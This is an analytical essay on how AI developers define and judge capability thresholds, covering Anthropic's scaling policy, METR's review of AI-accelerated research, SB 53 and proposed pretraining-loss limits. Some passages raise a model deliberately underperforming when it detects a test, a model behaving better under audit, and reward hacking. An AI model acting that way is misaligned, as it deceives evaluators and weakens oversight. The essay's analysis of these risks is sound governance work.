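Suppose a company would have to pause development, at a cost of $5 billion, if it declared that a model had crossed a threshold. It thinks that if it says nothing, it has a one-in-five chance of being caught, which would cost it $10 billion in lost trust and business. The expected cost of silence is then $2 billion, $3 billion less than the cost of the pause. If the pause cost only $1 billion, the company would do better to declare.

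A vague threshold makes this worse because nobody has to lie. When a model is close to replacing a junior researcher, staff can resolve each honest doubt in the company's favour, and each judgement may be defensible. Outside reviewers could counter this by making exposure more likely or by making the decision instead of the company.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the writing of version 3, cited this incentive in his defence of that version. He described enormous pressure inside Anthropic to find that models lacked the abilities that would trigger the strictest safeguards, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions. He saw no plausible way for it to protect its models from the best-resourced governments within about two years without pausing or slowing down almost as much. He thought such a pause would be a mistake while competitors carried on.

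Karnofsky also argued that the old policy had expected too much of a single danger threshold. After Anthropic activated ASL-3, it spent more than nine months looking for better evidence, including a randomised trial, and still could not show convincingly that the biological risk was high. A company can go for a long period without being able to prove that its model is safe or persuade anyone else that it is dangerous. If it paused at the start of that period, it might look alarmist and achieve little. He thought demanding but achievable goals worked better, and credited the old policy with pushing many teams to build defences against misuse that they would otherwise have neglected.

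In 2024 SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how companies manage AI risk, criticised version 2 of Anthropic's policy for replacing a 50 per cent success rate on listed tasks with descriptions of what a model could do, and specific safeguards with objectives. It warned that the company could relax its criteria as models improved and that the public would have to take its word. Anthropic said in its log of changes that fixed tests may miss new dangers or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

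SaferAI gave the old figure too much credit, since the tasks behind it were placeholders. Version 2 also did attach a number to the pace of progress. SaferAI's prediction about the descriptive threshold was better. Within 16 months Anthropic itself found the entry-level researcher test too subjective, and then dropped it.

Williams and Freund at first viewed version 3 rather negatively, mainly because it dropped the implied promise to pause. They thought this made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and worried that other companies would weaken their policies without adding anything in return. They became more positive after a closer look. The old promise had always been conditional, they doubted that Anthropic would have kept it, and they preferred honesty about this to a commitment the company would not follow. They also valued the Risk Reports, which cover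 some models that only staff use. But Anthropic would still, in their words, be "grading its own homework", because it sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

They also argued that if the real obstacle is that no company can safely slow down alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since partly addressed this complaint. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation with mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside companies and "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but that month the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). So Anthropic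 did not need a promise in order to pause, but without one it can also decide for itself when to resume. A pause on releases also does not stop the company from training stronger models for its own use.

The argument from incentives justifies only part of the rewrite. It is a good reason to lighten the consequences of crossing a threshold, since a company is then more likely to admit having crossed it, but not a reason to raise the threshold. Anthropic could have kept the entry-level researcher threshold and attached a public report to it, much as it was already doing with its sabotage reports. The July 2026 policy says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter duties may be sensible. By 10 November, the wording in Anthropic's stock market filing had changed from "may imminently meet" the new threshold to "has met" it, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del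 av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which at least fits Karnofsky's prediction about honesty.

### A line that OpenAI declared crossed

OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. The framework's 2025 text reserves that level for models that can, without human help, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

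AISI, the British institute that measured the effect of larger token budgets, reported on 1 December 2026 that its tests supported the rating. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, although nobody had planted a way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken in. The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start.

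Under the 2025 framework, a Critical rating takes effect while a model is still in development, and OpenAI must halt further work until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which had this rating, in November, so it must have concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release. AISI's test of the models' raw abilities cannot confirm that judgement.

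This case shows that companies will sometimes declare a line crossed, but the conditions were favourable. Outsiders can test hacking directly, because a model either gets into a network or does not, and an institute with access to the model would have quickly exposed a false denial. OpenAI could also bear the consequence. A threshold for automated research has neither advantage, because the evidence is mostly inside the company and the strictest safeguards may take years to build.

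### When a company policy becomes a legal document

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives some of these promises legal force. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. They must review the framework at least once a year and, if they make a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

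The law lets companies set their own thresholds. A developer may raise a threshold, or weaken the response it requires, as long as the developer publishes and explains the change. This does little to stop companies from openly redefining their thresholds, but it makes quietly ignoring them riskier, because a company that keeps the old wording and stops applying it is breaking the law. A company may also make an exception based on rivals' behaviour if its framework includes one.

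Companies and regulators may disagree about which changes are material. When Anthropic clarified its research threshold in April 2026, it said on its public update page that the edits did not significantly change the policy's substance. In the log inside the policy, it also called the changes mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that the new definition involved "some substantive changes". A company that considered such an edit immaterial would see no duty under SB 53 to justify it.

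SB 53 may not even apply to that edit. Anthropic meets its duties under the law through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, and its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. The law defines catastrophic risk through specific events, such as a weapons attack or a model escaping its developer's control, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Automated research is not one of those events, although it could make them more likely. A company can therefore keep its most ambitious thresholds in a voluntary document and rewrite them without having to justify the change to the state.

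The separation has limits, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements, wherever a company makes them, about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk. Anthropic could lawfully abandon a voluntary promise, but it would risk breaking the law if it claimed to still be keeping it.

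## A borderline case: had AI doubled the pace of research at Anthropic?

Between April and November 2026, Anthropic had to decide several times whether its models had crossed its automated research threshold. By then the policy contained a number, and the company had far more data than anyone outside it. Its answer still changed from no to not yet, then to perhaps imminently, and finally to yes.

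The dispute was about the pace of progress, not about whether models could replace the company's research staff. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sums up the July 2026 policy's test of pace in two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In addition, Anthropic must think the trend is likely to lead to even faster progress.

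### Turning progress into a slope

Anthropic measures progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI designed. Like the scale that Ho and colleagues used to compare old and new models, the index combines many benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions and tasks. It estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. In simplified form:

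expected result on a benchmark = S(steepness × (model's capability − benchmark's difficulty))

S is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the steepness is how sharply results on that benchmark improve as models get better. A computer searches for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results. Two models can then be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks they were tested on.

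Anthropic's version differs from Epoch's. Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version contains more coding and other multi-step tasks, while mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch's index.

The slope ratio compares the rate of gain on the index after a chosen date with the rate before it:

slope ratio = points gained per year after the date ÷ points gained per year before it

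A ratio of 2 means the pace has doubled. The policy describes progress in terms of effective compute, so using the index assumes that each point stands for the same multiple of effective compute. If it does, doubling the slope squares the yearly growth factor, from ninefold to 81-fold in the policy's example.

The measured speedup depends heavily on the date chosen for the break. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 at the start, 112 after a year, 120 after 18 months and 129 after 21 months. If we place the break at 12 months, the score rises by 12 points a year before it and about 23 a year after it, a ratio of 1.9. If we place it at 18 months, the rates are about 13 and 36 and the ratio is 2.7, but the new pace then depends on a single model.

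### The Mythos Preview decision

Anthropic faced this problem in April, when it published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored far above its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, on many benchmarks. The slope ratio ranged from about 1.86 to about 4.3, depending on the date chosen for the break. The threshold at the time was two years of progress in one year, so the lowest ratio fell just short of it and the highest was more than double it.

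The company based its decision on what had caused the gains, so it did not need to choose a date. It accepted that the gains were above the earlier trend, but judged them "specifically attributable to factors other than AI-accelerated R&D" and concluded that the model did not cross the threshold. It held the conclusion on automated research "with less confidence than for any prior model".

The timing makes this judgement more plausible than it may sound. Staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February, when most of the work on it was presumably done, so any help from AI must have come largely from weaker models. A leap in a model's abilities is therefore only weak evidence that AI built it, though it is evidence about how fast the company will build the next model.

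The card also includes a staff survey and three examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers. Such failures are good evidence that the model cannot replace the staff, but much weaker evidence about the pace of research, since a tool that makes many mistakes can still speed up the people who correct them.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its next full assessment, the August 2026 Risk Report, on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup of its research from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

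Anthropic was less definite in the version it kept private, where its central estimate was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true overall figure could plausibly be above two.

The private report went to METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free access to their models. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it "plausible that they had crossed their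 early warning threshold at the time".

According to Brinsa, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because in the policy's example a ratio of 1.97 means growth of about 76-fold a year, compared with 81-fold for a ratio of 2, and the difference is far too small to detect with these methods. "Not yet by a factor of 2" accurately described the central estimate, but it gave readers the impression that a gap had been measured.

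Anthropic and METR largely agreed about the evidence, since both thought a crossing was possible but not certain. The difference between "not yet" and "plausibly crossed" lay in how to treat a doubtful case. Under the 2025 policy, before Anthropic reversed the default for uncertain cases, the same private estimate, just below two with a plausible chance of exceeding it, would probably have counted as a crossing.

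The August figure also measures something slightly different from the slope ratio. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it as comparing the pace of research with what the pace would have been without AI, while the slope ratio compares the present with the past. The two agree only if progress without AI would have continued at its old rate, which nobody can observe.

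### Eleven weeks with the company's data

From 12 August to 29 October, a METR team studied whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how far AI was responsible. METR had asked similar questions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but said then that it was not checking compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies (METR, 2026). This time it had much more evidence, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, data on computing power and staffing, and interviews with roughly 15 employees. It did not ask to use the unreleased models itself.

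Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The table gives the published estimates from Brinsa's account and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The last column converts each estimate to yearly growth, using the policy's example of ninefold growth as the normal pace.

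| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with before | Yearly growth, if ninefold was normal |
|---|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times | 65-fold |
| The same, allowing for error in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Other assumptions about how hard the tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times | 22-fold |
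| The team's overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise | 81-fold, with 17-fold or 729-fold no surprise |

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is the most awkward for a rule, because more testing would not necessarily narrow it. How much improvement a point on the index represents depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Suppose the best models in three successive years score 100, 115 and 144. The gains are 15 and 29 points, a ratio of about 1.9. If each point above 115 represents only 60 per cent as much improvement as one below it, the second gain shrinks to about 17 and the ratio falls to about 1.2. METR found that most of its alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

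Unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace. The internal models make that view hard to maintain. But dprkay (2026), a reader who redrew METR's graph, found in *dprkay's Shortform* that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits the data quite well. On that reading, a good part of the apparent acceleration was a one-time jump, and the lasting change is clearly below the threshold of a doubling.

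Readers cannot fully check these judgements because much of the evidence is not public. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that it redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other AI developers. METR kept control of its conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the disagreement.

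Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Whose earlier pace?

METR's baseline was Anthropic's own progress from March 2024 to October 2025. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, a standard that is harder to meet if progress was uneven. According to dprkay, the newer trend in METR's graph rises by about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year. If Anthropic had once sustained 20 points a year without much help from AI, the ratio under the policy would be only about 1.45. How long a pace must last to count as "sustained" is another sorites question, and if the required period were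 short enough, almost any spurt would qualify.

METR warned that a slow stretch before late 2025 could make the later increase look bigger than it was. Soon after METR published, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist turned this into a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread begun that year and still in use. On Epoch's public index, the pace of the best models roughly doubled in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a further doubling at the frontier, the leading models would now be improving at four times the original rate, and they are not. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that Anthropic's acceleration may be the same one the leading models had in 2024, only later.

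This fits the lower figure of 1.4 that METR found when it included other developers. It also shows that the threshold leaves open whose earlier pace should be the baseline. If the baseline is the fastest earlier pace in the industry, OpenAI's progress after 2024 raises it, and Anthropic was some way short of doubling it. Compared with only its own history, Anthropic had doubled its pace or come close. A threshold meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement should probably not be triggered by a company that is only catching up. But a company that is behind could also be improving itself rapidly, so the industry's record is not obviously the right comparison either.

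METR partly agrees with the rival explanation. It judged that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025, and that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. These judgements are consistent only if the earlier causes faded as AI's contribution grew, while the overall pace stayed at about double. That could easily happen, since a new training method gives its largest gains early, but the slope alone cannot show that it did. Cotra also points out that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

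In interviews with METR, Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### Twelve times faster at a desk

In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their own work. The average answer was about twelvefold, which METR called very loose evidence. Cotra used a chain of rough estimates to show that a twelvefold speedup in individual work is compatible with a doubling in the pace of progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

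Cotra starts from the fact that capabilities grow through both computing power and better methods. In the policy's example, each contributes a factor of three a year, for a combined factor of nine. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. If computing power still contributes a factor of three, better methods must contribute 27, or 3 × 3 × 3, which means improving at three times their old pace. She puts the necessary speed-up at about 2.5 to 3 times, and uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

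Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

rate of discovery = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

If the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. She then adds some labour because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, and the next ones take more work to find. That brings her estimate to roughly tenfold, which she considers very uncertain.

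The match with the staff's twelvefold estimate is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on how much weight experiments are given. If they mattered twice as much as labour, tripling the rate of discovery would take 27 times the labour. The argument is more useful for showing how widely the possible meanings of "AI research is twice as fast" can differ. Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. On his assumptions, which some colleagues dispute, coding agents alone had already more than doubled researchers' output. Anthropic would then have crossed a "twice as fast" threshold based on output before its August report. The measure it had chosen in April was instead progress in what models can do, and there it was still debating differences in the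 second decimal place.

Cotra concluded on 6 November that the threshold "has already been crossed". She argued that the pace had about doubled, that AI was probably the main cause, and that the policy required little more. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence that the trend meets the requirement of leading to even faster progress. Her reading is reasonable, although it treats METR's baseline as if it were the fastest earlier rate.

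A few days before she wrote, Anthropic had told prospective investors in a stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. By 10 November the filing said that Anthropic had met it, a judgement its policy leaves to the company. But the title of METR's finding and the wording of the threshold, taken together, do not show that AI alone had doubled progress. If AI supplied 80 per cent of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same figure from METR's estimates. Anthropic's policy requires only that AI be a plausible and substantial cause of a doubling, so the company can meet its threshold even though, on the best available estimate, AI had not quite doubled the pace by itself.

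### What a sharper definition could settle

Some of the uncertainty came from measurement error. Models' test scores vary by chance, benchmarks contain faulty questions, and the trend line was fitted to only a handful of new models. These problems produced most of the width of the interval from 1.5 to 2.8. More models and better tests would narrow it, while the threshold's wording can only determine what happens while it is wide. A rule that applied when the central estimate reached 2 would have left Anthropic just below the threshold, at 1.9. A rule that applied when the interval included 2 would have covered Anthropic, and one that required the whole interval to exceed 2 would have exempted it until much later.

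Doubt about the baseline is the easiest to remove. Anthropic could have named the dates, models and companies in advance, for example by using its own fastest twelve months before October 2025 as the reference. That would have settled whether OpenAI's progress counts and prevented the April spread of 1.86 to 4.3. The definition would be arbitrary in borderline cases, but everyone could have applied it in the same way. Anthropic would also have had to choose the baseline before knowing which one would keep it below the threshold.

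"Progress" is partly ambiguous because it can refer to researchers' output, better methods or capable models. Anthropic resolved much of this ambiguity in April by choosing capabilities, but it is still unclear which capabilities count and how much. METR's evidence is strongest for tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, while deciding which experiment to run next is harder to score and may matter more. Anthropic could settle the word's meaning by defining progress as points on its index, but the result would depend on which benchmarks the company included and how it spaced the scale. METR has shown that reasonable choices of spacing alone can move the answer from 1.1 to 2.9.

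"Attributable" would be vague even with perfect data. Suppose hiring alone would have raised the pace to 1.4 times its old level, AI alone would have done the same, and the two together raised it to 1.96 times. Taking away either one removes 0.56 of the 0.96 gain, or 58 per cent. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because each factor makes the other more useful, and more measurement would not show how to divide the gain between them. A definition could stipulate one method, such as asking what would happen if the AI tools disappeared and everything else stayed the same. Everyone would then answer the same question, but they would still have to estimate how fast the company would work without those tools.

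Better wording could therefore have settled the baseline and part of the meaning of "progress", and made judgments about causes more consistent, but Anthropic still could not have used it to determine whether the true ratio in October was 1.9 or 2.1. The weakest point would still have been whether AI caused the speedup. Anthropic also had the most control over the evidence on that question, since it decided the Mythos Preview case on grounds that outsiders could not check and later redacted much of the material relevant to those grounds.

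### What the answer changed

Crossing the line required much less of Anthropic than it would have under the 2025 policy. If the company had declared in August that it had crossed, its security projects would already have been under way, and it would have had one significant piece of work left, the better method of finding weaknesses in safeguards. By November, it had almost nothing new to do.

Anthropic's stronger promises, to delay its work or to match its rivals' safeguards, depended on what other companies were doing. Neither promise followed from the slope ratio, whether it was 1.9 or 4.3.

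## Choosing what to measure: compute, loss, capability or company size

Anthropic struggled to tell whether it had crossed its research threshold mainly because it had chosen to measure a pace, which must be compared with a baseline and attributed to a cause. Other measures have different faults, and drafters can compare them by asking four questions. How closely does the measure track the risk? Can a developer know the result before building the model? Can outsiders check it? How hard is it for a developer to change the result without changing the risk?

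| Measure | Close to the risk | Known in advance | Outsiders can check it | Hard to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of one model | Less so every year | Yes | Only with the developer's records | Fairly |
| Pretraining loss | Only for the first stage of training | Roughly, from forecasts | Only with access to the pretrained model | No |
| Scores on capability tests | Closest | No | Yes, if they can run the model | Fairly for products on sale, less so for internal models |
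| A company's yearly spending on AI | Loosely | Yes | From audited accounts | Fairly |

Compute becomes a worse measure of risk as training becomes more efficient, and the leading companies expect this to continue. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Jared Kaplan's December post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single training run, even if it did nothing to slow its own research.

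### A limit on pretraining loss

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the leading AI companies to slow down together, but as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out, that left open how to measure the pace. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token of a text. Its loss on a text it has not seen before is:

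loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that token, and a model that gives it a probability of 1 scores 0. Pachocki mostly uses perplexity, which is the same quantity before taking the logarithm. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if choosing between two equally likely tokens.

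Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in Davidmanheim, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026). Developers would not cross a limit until they reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A further limit and milestone would follow.

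OpenAI also published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. Loss falls from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68. Getting from 0.732 to 0.70 would take OpenAI about two and a half months at the recent rate, compared with about a year and a half at the old one.

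But Pachocki admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be." A limit at 0.70 would therefore be exact, but the capabilities beyond it would be a guess. Loss still has advantages. Ordinary tests become too easy, while loss has kept falling through several generations of models. A developer can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and Kaplan agrees that it can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

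Companies' loss figures are not yet comparable. Suppose two models predict a file of code equally well, each with a total loss of 800. If one model's software splits the file into 1,000 tokens and the other's splits it into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.62. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a single limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner. The companies also test on different texts, so the 0.237 that Anthropic reports for Claude Fable 5.2 and the 0.761 that OpenAI reports for GPT-6.2 Astra do not show that one model predicts text three times as well as the other. Dividing the total loss on a shared set of texts by the number of characters would remove most of this problem.

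### Why loss missed the reasoning models

Kaplan mainly objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes later in training and has produced some of the largest recent gains. As evidence, he compares the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss, on its developer's own scale | Score on Anthropic's index |
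|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss usually gives "a lower bound on model capabilities" but no upper bound. A low loss shows that a model is fairly capable, but a model with a high loss may be capable too. A safety limit needs to show that the models it permits are weak, because nobody examines them.

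The scores come from Anthropic's own index, but OpenAI's loss figures independently support the same conclusion. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, although almost three years separated them. A loss limit just below that level would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI achieved in between. In 2026, by contrast, loss has fallen several times faster, while the capability index has not sped up as much, so there is no stable rate for converting one into the other. Caputo warned in January 2025 that laws on frontier AI assumed larger pretraining was the way to more capable models. A loss limit would rest on much the same assumption.

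Kaplan also argues that developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They usually make smaller adjustments to a model towards the end of pretraining, and if they changed that schedule, they could finish with a higher loss and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. They could also add other training goals, or train the model only on text formatted differently from the test text. None of this would hurt sales, because customers do not choose a model by its loss. A company that wanted a low score on a capability index would have to make its product worse or lie about it, and an auditor would have a better chance of catching the lie.

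Kaplan's remaining objection is that if a limit restricted pretraining alone, companies could take smaller pretrained models and apply much more reinforcement learning, perhaps including ordinary text prediction under another name. He thinks this would be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores. 机器之心 reports his figures from automated audits of four Claude models, in which a lower score means less misbehaviour. The scores were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 (the smallest), 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (the largest).

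This evidence is weak because it covers only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 was also the best at noticing that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for the audit. But OpenAI has evidence that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Kaplan replies that better pretraining also produces better monitors. The prediction that work would shift does not depend on this dispute, since a limit on one stage of training gives developers a reason to move their effort into the others.

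### When is a high loss a cheat?

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, gives a deliberately silly example of manipulation. A company could build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, and since −log(0) is infinite, a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite. An auditor who read the training code would notice this manipulation.

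*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) expresses more concern about cases in which nobody can tell whether the company has cheated. A developer might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, because this works better. It might also change how its software splits text. Either change could raise the measured loss and still have an honest purpose. "Gaming the measure" is therefore a vague term, and a company could move towards it through small technical choices, each easy to defend. An auditor could run a short extra round of training to recover any prediction skill the developer had hidden, but would still have to decide how much extra training was fair.

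Larsen and colleagues see two further problems. Companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using fully. Progress could then jump if the limit ended or a company broke it, and a thief could use the discoveries while the limit was still in place. They also think further training may already be enough to turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build stronger systems despite the limit.

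Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, because even a temporary one gains time, although they prefer other ways of slowing AI down. The limit would be harmful on balance only if the later jump from stored-up methods outweighed the benefit of the delay. Companies could amend the standard when somebody found a way around it, and obvious cheating would probably come to light. The gap left by reinforcement learning makes the proposal incomplete, which is a reason to add other limits later. Their support depends on a reasonable third party judging compliance, and they would like the proposal much better if it also restricted research into new training methods.

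Their argument and Kaplan's are compatible if the limit is a first step that companies would build on. They are less compatible if governments adopt the limit and consider the matter settled. Larsen and colleagues think the benefit of having any real standard outweighs that risk, but the 10^26 threshold is a reason to doubt this, since legislators copied the number without the accompanying description of danger.

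### A year behind the best

Capability tests measure something much closer to the danger, but a drafter has to choose between a fixed threshold and a relative one. A fixed threshold might cover any model that can complete a certain kind of cyberattack, while a relative one might cover any model no more than a year behind the best. The EU's AI Act takes a relative approach in its systemic-risk rules, defining "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models.

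A regulator would apply the one-year version by looking up the best score from a year earlier and covering every model that matched or beat it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, at about 154 on its public index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If that was the best score at the time, the threshold in November 2026 would be about 154. Because of that uncertainty, a model scoring 153 or 157 could belong on either side of it.

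This line updates without a vote, and it never fills up with models that have long been surpassed. But "a year" covers a wider range of models when progress is fast. Epoch AI found that the best score grew almost twice as quickly over two recent years as over the two before, so a one-year rule would have come to cover a range of scores nearly twice as wide. If the leading companies paused for a year, the line would rise to their best model, and the rule would stop covering a rival's model just below it, even though that model was no safer than before.

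The rule would also have to define "the best". Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index in November 2026, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its strongest model on sale. Other developers cannot work out the threshold if it depends on internal models, but if internal models are excluded, a company can keep the threshold low by keeping its best work private.

A relative threshold suits a rule meant to reveal what is new, because new dangers should appear first in the leading models. It works poorly for a rule against a known danger, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't lose that ability when a better model is released.

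Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the maximum score. If a benchmark has 100 questions, four of them faulty, and the best models score 95 and 96, it can no longer show which model is better or by how much. It therefore cannot support a relative threshold, though it could still support a fixed threshold of 50 if developers had not trained on the questions. An index postpones this problem only as long as someone keeps adding harder tests.

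A model can also do worse in a test than in use, and the cause may be accidental. AISI's cybersecurity tests showed how much a small token budget can understate a model's capability. The index figures have a similar weakness, because Anthropic tested its Claude models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's models only as the public can use them. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, three points below Fable 5.2, and the difference in testing could explain some or all of that gap.

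Underperformance can also be deliberate. A developer could give the tester a version with fewer tools or less time per task, or a model that detects a test could underperform on purpose. Kaplan is right that low scores hurt a company that sells the model. That argument is much weaker for a model used only by the company's own staff, because it has no customers and outsiders may not know it exists. Such internal models matter most to a threshold for automated research.

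A fixed capability threshold can therefore be closely tied to the danger and still apply too late. The developer learns whether the model crosses the threshold only after paying to build it, and a weak test may delay that finding further.

### Regulating the company

If every property of a model is a poor trigger, a law can use a property of the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the large businesses that develop the most powerful systems, perhaps identified by their annual spending on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level because their products are risky and change quickly.

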